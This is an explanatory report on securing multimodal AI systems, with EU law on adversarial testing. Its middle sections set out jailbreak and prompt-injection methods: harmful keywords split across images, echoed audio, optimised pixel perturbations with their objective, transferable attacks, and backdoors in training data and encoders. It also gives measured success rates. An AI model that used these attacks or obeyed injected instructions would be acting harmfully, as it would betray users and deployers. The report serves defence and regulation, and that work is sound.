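# Security audits, adversarial testing and incident response rules for multimodal AI systems

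## What is a multimodal AI system, and what would the rules require?

A multimodal AI system processes more than one kind of input or output (modality), such as text, images, sound or video. Examples include an assistant that answers questions about a photograph, a program that turns a recorded meeting into minutes, and an agent that operates a computer by reading screenshots. The term covers both the model and the software and tools around it, because the damage an attacker can do depends largely on what those tools can access.

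Each modality gives an attacker another way in. Since about 2023, researchers, industry bodies and governments have suggested that organisations behind multimodal systems should submit them to regular security audits, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses, and prepare for attacks that succeed anyway. Some of this is already law for some systems in some places, but much more of it is advice.

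### How a picture or a recording enters a language model

Most current multimodal systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is the unit of the model's input and output; for text, it is a word or part of one. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, a text token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. An image of up to 384 pixels a side counts as 258 tokens, a second of audio as 32 and a second of video as 263. A small image therefore takes up about as much of the model's input as 150 to 200 words.

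Pictures have no fixed vocabulary like the one text tokens come from, so a component called an encoder has to compute their units. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), Tencent's technical report on a model that transcribes documents, images, audio and video, describes the steps. The software cuts an image into patches of a fixed size and, with one matrix multiplication, turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. For sound, it first computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the recording has in each band of pitch at each moment. A few more layers shorten the chart in time, leaving a fixed number of vectors per second. A neural network then adjusts each vector based on the others, the software merges neighbouring vectors to save space, and a last step converts them to the length the language model uses.

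Many systems have separate encoders for vision and audio, while Tencent's has one for both. Both designs convert photographs, recordings and typed questions into vectors of the same length before the language model processes them.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the general case in three lines:

- An encoder turns each input Xᵢ into a representation: Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ).
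- A fusion step combines the representations: Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ).
- A decoder produces the output: Y = g(Z).

Anyone who controls one of the inputs therefore has some influence over Z, and through it over Y, even if everything the user typed is harmless.

### Why the model has no dependable way to tell material from instructions

A person who asks an assistant to summarise a scanned letter wants the letter treated as material to examine, but nothing reliably marks it that way for the model. Even the developer's standing instructions, which tell the model how to behave in a given product, count as input tokens in Google's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes the result as a single stream in which trusted instructions and untrusted data arrive together.

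In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C describes a recruiter's system that tells a language model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. The CV need not be text, since the candidate could have put the same sentence in a scanned page or a recorded introduction.

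Older software had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, since underneath "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise certain instructions, marking passages as data, or scanning for suspicious content. But *Agent Security* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past explicit markers, and conjectures that this will remain true of any defence inside the model.

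*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that place instructions and data in one shared space of vectors without some enforced separation between the two. The proof does not rule out different designs or controls outside the model, such as a rule that an assistant reading strangers' emails may not send money, whatever the emails contain.

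When a multimodal system extracts text from an image, the text may lose any record of where it came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this as an open problem: an instruction from an image should not gain authority merely because software has converted it to text, so labels of origin and trust would have to survive the conversion.

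With current designs, nobody could meet a rule that required these systems to be immune to attack. A rule can sensibly require measures that make attacks less likely to succeed, reduce the damage they do, and detect them quickly. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Attacks, and who answers for the system

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately altered to cause a model to make a mistake, often in a way people do not notice. In Jain and colleagues' notation, the attacker adds a change δ to an input X and limits its size, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so that X + δ still looks or sounds like X. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output counts as success, while in a targeted attack, the attacker searches for the δ that brings the output closest to one chosen beforehand.

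Some ways of measuring the size of δ allow a faint change to every pixel, while others allow a large change to very few. The extreme case is the one-pixel attack, which changes only one. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a useful test of how fragile a classifier is but a limited threat in practice, since sensor noise, compression or a change of lighting can easily undo the change to a single pixel.

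A **prompt injection** is an instruction hidden in material that a model processes, which the model then follows as if its user had given it. Usage varies, and in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, a medical study, the user adds the hidden instruction, in places such as metadata, white space and images. David C uses "indirect prompt injection" only when the attacker has no direct access to the system and instead writes something that the system will later process.

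A **jailbreak** is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The same doctored image can serve as both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, but the difference matters in practice. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection, where the attacker may never have held an account. A company that watches only for misbehaving customers will therefore miss indirect injections.

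The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal under stated test conditions. The figure means little without those conditions, and Morshed and colleagues list what a good report gives with it, including the number of queries the attacker needed and how visible the change to the input was. The rate can vary greatly with modality. *Beyond Text* (2025) recorded 0% for text attacks and above 75% for multimodal attacks.

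EU law divides responsibility between the **provider**, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the **deployer**, which uses it in its own work. If a company sells a program that reads X-rays and a hospital runs it, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Typically the provider can change the model, while the deployer is the first to notice a problem, so a duty that falls on only one of them tends to leave a gap in detecting or fixing problems.

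### The proposal

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance by more than sixty researchers led by China Telecom's AI institute, gives the fullest statement of the idea. It proposes turning resistance to attack from a technical goal into a "lifecycle governance requirement". Before deployment, high-risk systems would undergo threat modelling (working out who might attack, and how), red teaming that adapts to the defences it meets, and stress tests on standard benchmarks. The tests would cover both white-box conditions, where the attacker knows the model's internals, and black-box conditions, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. After deployment, organisations would keep "prompt-injection logs", monitor the attack success rate, and have procedures for escalating incidents and patching the system.

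The survey also proposes independent audits, with penalties for auditors who falsify reports or collude with the companies they examine. Passing a benchmark once would not permanently clear a system for deployment. A model update, new data, a new prompt template or a different user population should each trigger a new evaluation. Test results would go into the audit report, and the audit report into the release checklist. Monitoring would use the approved thresholds, and any incident would inform further testing.

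Put together, the proposal has three parts.

**Regular security audits.** An audit is a structured check of a system and its safeguards against stated criteria, by an internal or outside auditor. A 2024 article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had proposed mandatory independent audits for high-risk AI. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) applies the idea specifically to multimodal models, alongside disclosures by developers and labels for users. *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets the interval between audits at a year or less and also takes account of material changes such as a new model architecture. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that compliance risks becoming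 "a box-checking exercise" unless the checks test real security outcomes.

**Adversarial testing**, also called red teaming, means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The practice came from conventional cybersecurity. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends that automated tools do most of the testing, continuously, and that human experts concentrate on complex or novel attacks.

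The rules would require incident response suited to these weaknesses, which means detecting, containing, investigating, repairing and reporting security failures. U.S. and UK guidelines from November 2023 asked for some of this. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* quotes them as saying that staff should be trained in AI-related incidents and customers should get good audit logs at no extra charge. Morshed and colleagues also want incidents reported to the authorities within 72 hours, including their impact and the steps taken to limit it. They also propose public registers of vulnerabilities and legal protection for researchers who disclose flaws responsibly.

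Only some of these proposals are specific to images and sound. Jiang and colleagues direct their duties at high-risk systems in general. They discuss multimodal systems because they find that existing defences generalise worst there, and because they want red teams to keep probing for "multimodal manipulation patterns". Morshed and colleagues focus on images and draw a distinction that a general rule would miss. They argue that a cloud service that analyses medical scans should be shown to withstand digital alterations, while a system with a camera should also be tested against physical attacks. They would not hold a vendor automatically liable for a weakness that exists only in the laboratory.

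The main argument for these duties so far is that defences that developers tune to one fixed kind of attack often weaken against adaptive, unfamiliar or cross-modal attacks. That is a good reason to test often, but it is weaker support for any particular audit interval or reporting deadline.

### Which documents bind anyone

The existing rules come in several legal forms, and they are easy to confuse because they use much the same language.

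A statute, such as the EU's AI Act, is binding law, and an authority or a court can penalise those who break it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start to apply in stages. *EU AI Act, US NIST Target Cyberattacks on AI Systems* (2024), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the Act's requirements on cybersecurity and incident reporting as material.

Statutes tend not to specify techniques. They may require an "appropriate" level of security and leave the engineering to a harmonised standard, a technical document that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Following the standard is voluntary, but companies have a strong incentive to do so once the EU's Official Journal lists it. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise.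 An unlisted European standard carries no such presumption.

A code of practice sets out commitments that companies can choose to adopt, and its force depends on whether a law backs it. Providers of general-purpose models can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the AI Act. The British and Canadian codes described in the IAPP article both recommend red teaming, but no such statute backed them.

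Guidance is advice from a public body, such as David C's post or the risk management profile for generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency. Ignoring guidance breaks no law, but it can become binding when a customer writes it into a contract or a government makes it a condition of purchase.

A document's wording is a poor guide to whether it is binding. *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, by HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, discusses ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for securing AI systems. The article says the standard "explicitly requires" organisations to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, but also that the standard "is not itself a requirement", though it may well influence audits and procurement. Both statements are correct, because an organisation must publish the policy to claim conformity with the standard, but does not have to claim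 conformity unless a law or contract obliges it to.

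## How do attacks through images, sound and video work?

*Beyond Text*, an October 2025 study by researchers at the security company Enkrypt AI, recorded success rates of 0% for plain-text attacks and above 75% for attacks through pictures and sound. The higher figure applies only to some models and one kind of request.

The study's counts correspond to 190 harmful requests: 100 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials, 60 about other harmful subjects such as drugs and hate speech, and 30 about child sexual exploitation. Each request has one typed version, three picture versions and six spoken versions, for a total of 1,900 prompts. One picture version shows the whole request as writing, next to a harmless typed prompt. Another spreads the harmful keyword over several small pictures, and a third moves only the harmful phrase into a picture. In the spoken versions,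 a synthetic voice reads the request, with or without effects such as an echo or a change of pitch, speed or volume.

On the weapons requests, pictures with a divided keyword succeeded 85–89% of the time against Meta's two Llama 4 models. The best picture attacks on the other two vision models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese GLM-4.5V, succeeded 17–24% of the time. Recordings with an echo succeeded 75% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% against an audio version of GPT-4o. On the general harmful requests, the best picture attack succeeded 40.8% of the time against Llama 4, and most audio attacks stayed below 10%.

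With 100 weapons requests per version, a gap between 0% and 75% is not due to chance, but the researchers overstate how general it is. They write that the echo and the divided keyword succeeded more than 70% of the time on every model, which their own results for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V contradict. They also contrast 0% for GPT-4o in text with 74% in audio, although they tested text and images on an August 2024 version and audio on an October 2024 preview. Plain speech without effects is a fairer baseline, and it already succeeded 25% of the time on the audio model. The echo therefore added about 49 points, and the change from text to speech added at most 25.

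GPT-4.1 automatically graded whether each answer was inappropriate but did not check whether its instructions would work. About half of the 305 Llama 4 Scout answers that GPT-4.1 counted as successes were instructions with a warning.

### Harmful requests moved out of the text

These attacks put the harmful part of a request in a picture or recording and keep the typed part harmless, so a filter that checks only typed text does not detect them. The model then combines the two parts and answers the whole request. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

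A developer can respond by extracting the writing from pictures and checking that too. Attackers get around this by splitting the request so that no single part looks harmful. Video gives them even more places to put the parts. Jain and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, in which cues spread across frames got past defences that had worked for single images. Researchers have paid much less attention to sound and video than to pictures. Of the 65 studies whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video, nine involve audio and four deal with video specifically.

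*Beyond Visual Safety* (2026) combined pictures and text to make models produce prohibited images. The combinations succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 2% and 4% for two text-only methods. Against Gemini 1.5 Flash they succeeded 95% of the time, but the text-only methods also did better, at 37% and 55%. The paper gives a January 2026 release date for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, so it is unclear which versions the researchers tested.

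Adding an image to a harmful request does not seem to make it much more likely to succeed. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and colleagues at the data company Appen used 363 harmful scenarios written by experienced red teamers. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version that used the same strategy with an image. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni in English and Mexican Spanish, and nine native speakers of each language rated the answers. Attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time with text alone and 24.4% with an image.

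Differences in method help reconcile this with *Beyond Text*. In 211 of Appen's 363 scenarios, the harmful content was in the typed text and the image was harmless, whereas Enkrypt's researchers always put the harmful content in the image. The teams also counted success differently, since Appen's included any answer that a rater placed above "not at all harmful". Together, the studies suggest, but do not prove, that success depends on how well the attacker disguises the request, and that a second modality offers more ways to disguise it.

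Attackers can deliver existing text jailbreaks as speech. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) tested five models that accept both speech and text. Plain harmful requests mostly failed, whether spoken or typed. Text jailbreaks converted to audio worked about as well as attacks designed for sound, and often better. The same jailbreaks worked even better when typed. A tester who tries only echoes and odd voices would therefore miss some of the strongest audio attacks.

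### Changes computed to mislead the model

People can read or hear the content of most of the attacks described so far. An optimised attack instead uses changes that may be too small to notice. Someone with a copy of the model can compute, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would make a chosen answer more likely. Software adjusts all the pixels accordingly, recomputes the effects and repeats the process many times. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, write the goal as:

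minimise −log p(y | x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

In this formula, x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, t the typed request and y the harmful answer the attacker wants. The first expression shrinks as the model becomes more likely to give that answer, and the second limits how much any one pixel can change. The same approach works on the waveform of a recording, where it can hide a command people do not hear.

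Zhang and colleagues tested optimised pictures on three small open models. Requests in plain text succeeded 5–6% of the time, and the pictures raised this to 84% for Qwen3-VL, 86% for InternVL3.5 and 98% for Gemma 3. The results varied by subject, and requests for malware succeeded less than 10% of the time against InternVL3.5.

They also tested whether working pictures are isolated cases. They took two pictures that both worked against Qwen3-VL and blended one into the other in equal steps. Only 12 of the 21 pictures along the way worked, but when they optimised a curved path between the same two pictures, all 21 worked. An attacker can therefore produce many different working pictures, so a blocklist of known ones offers little protection.

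### Why some attacks transfer between models

Attackers rarely have a copy of a commercial model, so they often build an attack on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one. To improve the odds, Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether the target model would answer a request and whether its answer would be harmful, then used these predictions to guide the optimisation of the attack. The classifiers need examples of how the target responded to earlier attacks, so the method still involves some contact with it.

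In September and October 2026, attack images built using Qwen3-VL succeeded 42% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 47% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Images that only showed the request as text succeeded 17% and 20% of the time, respectively. These averages cover 13 categories, some of them fairly mild. Financial advice (60%) and legal opinions (56%) were among the most successful categories against GPT-5.6, and few people would call an unwanted legal opinion a security failure. The results are therefore good evidence that attacks built on one model transfer to others, but they are a poor estimate of how often an attacker would obtain something dangerous.

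Attacks can transfer between models partly because multimodal models share components. Jain and colleagues explain that developers often reuse encoders pretrained on large collections of pictures or recordings, and that a model inherits its encoder's weaknesses. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Dong and colleagues optimised pictures against vision encoders they could inspect, then used those pictures to make Google's Bard give wrong descriptions, even though they could not inspect Bard's internals. Keeping a model's weights secret makes such attacks harder but does not rule them out.

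### Instructions aimed at agents

If a model can use tools, a picture can influence its actions as well as its answers. Jain and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Fu and colleagues in which an altered picture caused an assistant to use tools such as a calendar, although the user's typed request was unrelated to them. In a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues, a single picture jailbroke a large population of agents.

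Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are especially exposed, because any web page, advertisement or email on the screen becomes part of their input. Anthropic published success rates for such attacks in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report that accompanied the model. In the computer-use test, attack software from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, refining its attacks as it went. Two of the 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded.

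The browser test used 110 web environments with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time without additional safeguards and never with them. Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than tailoring them to Fable 5.1. The agents encountered some attacks in screenshots and others as page text, and the success rate does not separate the two.

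Gray Swan also ran a benchmark of attacks from public competitions. With 15 attempts per attacker, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it controlled a screen, 0.3% when coding and 0% when it used other tools. Across the whole benchmark, the rate was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 24–53% for most of the others. Anthropic left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models.

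These low rates depend heavily on the attacker. In a separate coding test, Gray Swan's usual attack software succeeded in 9% of attempts against Fable 5.1. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 57% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports no comparable test of screen control with the stronger software, so the 0.07% rate may be due more to weaker attack software than to the model's resistance.

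### Objects in front of a camera

An attacker can target a robot or vehicle by placing something in its surroundings, such as a sign with misleading words or a printed pattern that causes the model to misidentify objects. The attacker does not need access to the device or its network.

Physical attacks are harder to build than digital ones because a camera captures a printed object from changing distances and angles, in changing light. The attacker therefore needs a larger pattern that works across many views, though it can still look like an ordinary part of the scene.

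Cao and colleagues showed in 2025 that visual triggers in the physical world can make vision-language models misinterpret a scene. According to Jain and colleagues, the triggers were designed to fit their surroundings and stayed effective under physical-world constraints. The result concerns misinterpretation of a scene, not control over a machine. Whether a misread sign causes an accident also depends on the vehicle's other sensors and control software, so a realistic test has to include them.

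### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant altered examples in the data a developer will use to train a model. Multimodal models are exposed to this because they learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, many of them from the web.

In *Shadowcast*, a 2024 study that Jain and colleagues describe, Xu and colleagues added pairs of pictures and text that looked normal to people to the training data of models. A small number of pairs was enough to make the models misidentify what a picture showed or describe it in a persuasive but misleading way. The attack also worked on models with other designs and when the pictures were compressed.

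A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular pattern in a picture, and then produces the output the attacker chose. Yin and colleagues (2025) built backdoors that need no special pattern and activate when the conversation turns to a certain object or concept. Ordinary tests can easily miss such backdoors because testers would have to come across the trigger by chance.

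Reused components make the problem harder to contain. Liu and Zhang (2025) put a backdoor into a vision encoder, and the models built on that encoder inherited the backdoor although nobody had altered their language models. A developer that checks only its own training data would not find it.

### Why safety training on text protects only in part

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using examples that have mostly been text. When the same request arrives as a picture, the encoder turns it into different vectors than the text would produce. The model may have learned to read words in images from captions and scanned pages without learning to refuse harmful requests in that form. *Beyond Text* similarly suggests that simple changes move the input away from the safety training examples while keeping its meaning clear.

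In Enkrypt's tests, refusals learned from text largely carried over to sound. Requests made in plain speech almost never succeeded for most subjects, but those about weapons succeeded 19% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% against GPT-4o's audio version. *The Alignment Curse* suggests that weaknesses carry over too, since jailbreaks that defeat safety training in text often still work when spoken.

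Ford and colleagues found another sign that safeguards for text and images differ. When they switched from English to Spanish, role-play and similar verbal tricks became less effective, while attacks with openly harmful images became more effective. They conclude that the two kinds of attack exploit separate mechanisms. That is plausible, but they studied only the models' answers, not how the models produced them.

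### Which weaknesses have newer models reduced?

The clearest improvement is in Anthropic's agents that control a screen. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the later figures come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. All the figures are for models that reason at length before acting.

| Model | Success rate per attempt, without safeguards | Attacker succeeds at least once in 200 attempts, without safeguards | The same, with safeguards |
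|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 43% (6 of 14 scenarios) | 36% (5 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 7% (1 of 14) | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 14% (2 of 14) | 14% (2 of 14) |

The fall is large, but changes in the tests may account for some of it. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the later card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%.

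Progress against image jailbreaks is less consistent. Ford and colleagues compared their English results with those for earlier models on the same scenarios. The success rate of image attacks fell from 61% to 46% for Mistral's models and from 45% to 32% for Alibaba's. It rose from 7% to 11% for Anthropic's models and from 8% to 19% for OpenAI's. Text attacks succeeded less often against both companies' newer models, so a text-only test would have shown only the improvement. OpenAI's newer model was about equally vulnerable to text and image attacks.

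Results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that optimised images were still a problem in autumn 2026. The experiments with sound, on models such as GPT-4o's audio version and Gemini 2.5, are too old to establish how well current models resist audio attacks.

### What defences gain and lose

**Adversarial training** means generating attacks during training and teaching the model to respond correctly to them. Jiang and colleagues consider it the most effective defence for vision models. It takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to generate the attacks as well as train on them. No developer can cover every possible change to a picture or recording. *Beyond Text* adds that a model trained this way may start to refuse harmless material that resembles an attack.

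**Input cleaning** tries to remove the attack before the model processes it. Software can compress or blur a picture, even out the volume of a recording, or use a generative model to reconstruct a clean version. This can disrupt faint computed changes, but a readable instruction will usually survive if the rest of the picture stays legible. Stronger cleaning can also remove details the user needs, such as a small mark on a medical scan. Even computed changes can survive cleaning. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack pictures still worked after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring.

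**Filters** check the input, the answer or an agent's planned action for signs of an attack. Some text filters flag prompts with improbable sequences of words, but they can't detect an attack hidden in an image when the typed prompt is ordinary. A filter for multimodal systems can compare modalities, for example by transcribing a recording and checking whether the model would have refused the transcript. Enkrypt's researchers proposed this but had not tested it. They warn that it could multiply the cost of running the system, and that aggressive filtering may reject legitimate input from people with disabilities or non-standard dialects.

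Filters that inspect material before the model acts on it had uneven benefits in Anthropic's tests. In the coding test with the stronger attack software, they cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. In the computer-use test, they made no difference to the two attacks that succeeded.

One safeguard can also weaken another. When a filter for dangerous cyber or biology content blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead. In the browser test without the additional safeguards, an older model answered in about one in six attempts, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed most of the successful attacks.

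## Which laws require adversarial testing, and which kinds of input do they cover?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to conduct adversarial testing. It covers only the most capable general-purpose models and does not mention images, sound or video. Article 15, on high-risk systems, lists adversarial examples among the threats a provider may have to address, but it does not specify types of input or expressly require testing. China requires security assessments of public services that generate text, images, audio or video, and South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks. A US executive order of June 2026 set up government access to new models, but developers can refuse access.

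### High-risk systems: Article 15

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use. Some high-risk systems serve listed purposes, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. Others are products such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. An assistant does not become high-risk merely by accepting pictures, but it does if a company sells it for assessing candidates in recorded job interviews.

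Article 15 of the Act requires providers to ensure that their systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*, online guide to the Act). Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance.

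Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering accidents and paragraph 5 as covering attacks. It is a robustness problem if images from a hospital's new X-ray machine confuse the diagnostic software, and a cybersecurity problem if someone alters a scan to hide a tumour. The Act's cybersecurity rules therefore cover most of what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness.

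Paragraph 5 also requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", against threats specific to AI: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". The list covers several attacks through images and sound. The altered scan is an adversarial example, and a vision encoder with a backdoor is a poisoned pre-trained component. Prompt injection is not on the list, but the general duty should cover it, because an outsider who hides instructions in a picture is exploiting a vulnerability to alter the system's outputs.

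Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the attacker is the user, and a paying customer may not count as an "unauthorised third party". Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks under cybersecurity because they exploit weaknesses to get around safety limits. That seems the better reading, but a provider could dispute it.

The article does not specify types of input, so its general wording can cover any kind, including kinds that nobody has thought of attacking yet. But a provider can also decide that measures against, say, altered recordings are not "appropriate" for its product. That would be hard to defend for a face recognition system, which takes only pictures, and easier for a recruitment tool that mainly reads CVs and accepts an optional video.

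Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attack but leaves the method to the provider. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before putting them on the market, as part of managing risk, but does not specify adversarial tests. A provider would struggle to show that its system resists attack without adversarial testing, so the two articles together strongly imply a duty to do it.

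*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the proposed Act by the European Commission's research centre, concludes that the requirement applies to the whole system, not only the model. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component separately and then combine the results. In a multimodal system, the components might include a camera, transcription software, an encoder and several filters. Anthropic's browser tests show why this matters, since most of the successful attacks were on an older backup model.

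Deployers have a lighter duty under Article 26. They must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, which include its cybersecurity measures. This duty does not require a hospital, for example, to run adversarial tests on the X-ray software it has bought.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets some providers satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through another law. A high-risk system counts as meeting those requirements if it meets the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that this applies only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.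 Whether providers who use this option test for altered pictures will depend on how fully the declaration covers AI-specific attacks.

### General-purpose models: Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

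*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

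Unlike Article 15, this provision expressly requires attacking the model, but the testing must aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. A picture that gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon is clearly relevant, but one that makes an assistant forward a single user's calendar to a stranger probably isn't, unless the same weakness could affect many users at once.

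Article 55 does not specify how many attacks testers must try, what share may succeed or how often tests must be repeated. Recital 114 states that evaluation should take place in particular before a provider first puts a model on the market, and that internal or independent external testers can do it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties.

The Act mentions modalities elsewhere, in its annexes. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the technical documentation that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep, including "the modality (e.g. text, image)" of inputs and outputs. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their measures for adversarial testing, "where applicable". According to the European Commission's guide, Annex XII requires information for companies that build on the model to cover modalities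 and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. Annex XIII, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes input and output modalities among the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk.

A provider must document that its model accepts recordings and describe how it tested the model, but no provision expressly requires the tests to include recordings. Officials could spot the omission by comparing the two parts of the documentation. To treat it as a breach, they would have to argue that text-only testing of a model that accepts sound no longer reflects the state of the art. The published attacks on multimodal models make that argument reasonable, particularly for weapons.

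### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary Code comes closest to requiring tests with images and sound. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what signatories promise to do under Article 55. Measure 3.2 commits them to state-of-the-art evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk" and lists red teaming and other adversarial testing as example methods.

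The signatory has to work out which modalities are relevant. For chemical and biological weapons, testing with typed requests alone would be hard to justify when the model accepts pictures, given Enkrypt's results for Llama 4. Text and code may well be enough to test a model's ability to find flaws in software.

An appendix lists the ability to process "text, images, audio, video, and further modalities" as a potential source of systemic risk, along with the ability to operate a computer. Signatories must take these sources into account when they identify risks. This makes it harder for them to claim that they never considered a modality, but it doesn't require them to test every one.

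The Code requires tests of a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be robust enough under "adversarial pressure", and Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations to check this to the extent that a signatory's case for safety depends on the safeguards. Both provisions give jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (retraining a model to remove its safeguards) as examples. Neither mentions prompt injection, although it is the main threat to agents that read screenshots.

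Several details in the appendices would make a real difference to multimodal tests:

- **Strength of the attacker.** Testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model when they try to bring out its dangerous capabilities. The choice of attacker can change a result greatly, as Gray Swan's coding test showed.
- **Conditions of use.** Tests must match the tools and software with which people are expected to use the model. If a company plans to sell an agent that controls a screen, it should therefore test the model with a screen.
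- **Quality of the evidence.** Evaluations must be valid and reproducible. The glossary suggests large enough samples, checks of statistical significance and repeated runs under different conditions.
- **Time and access.** The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

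Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training or a new group of users. The lighter evaluations do not have to meet the appendix's standards. If a signatory plans a change that would materially affect a model's capabilities, it must update its report to the EU's AI Office and complete a new assessment before the change reaches the market. Adding voice input to a text model would very likely count as such a change.

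That report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must also explain how the signatory ran and scored the tests, and give at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can therefore find out whether a company attacked its model with pictures or only with text. Samwald and colleagues also provide for outside evaluators in many cases.

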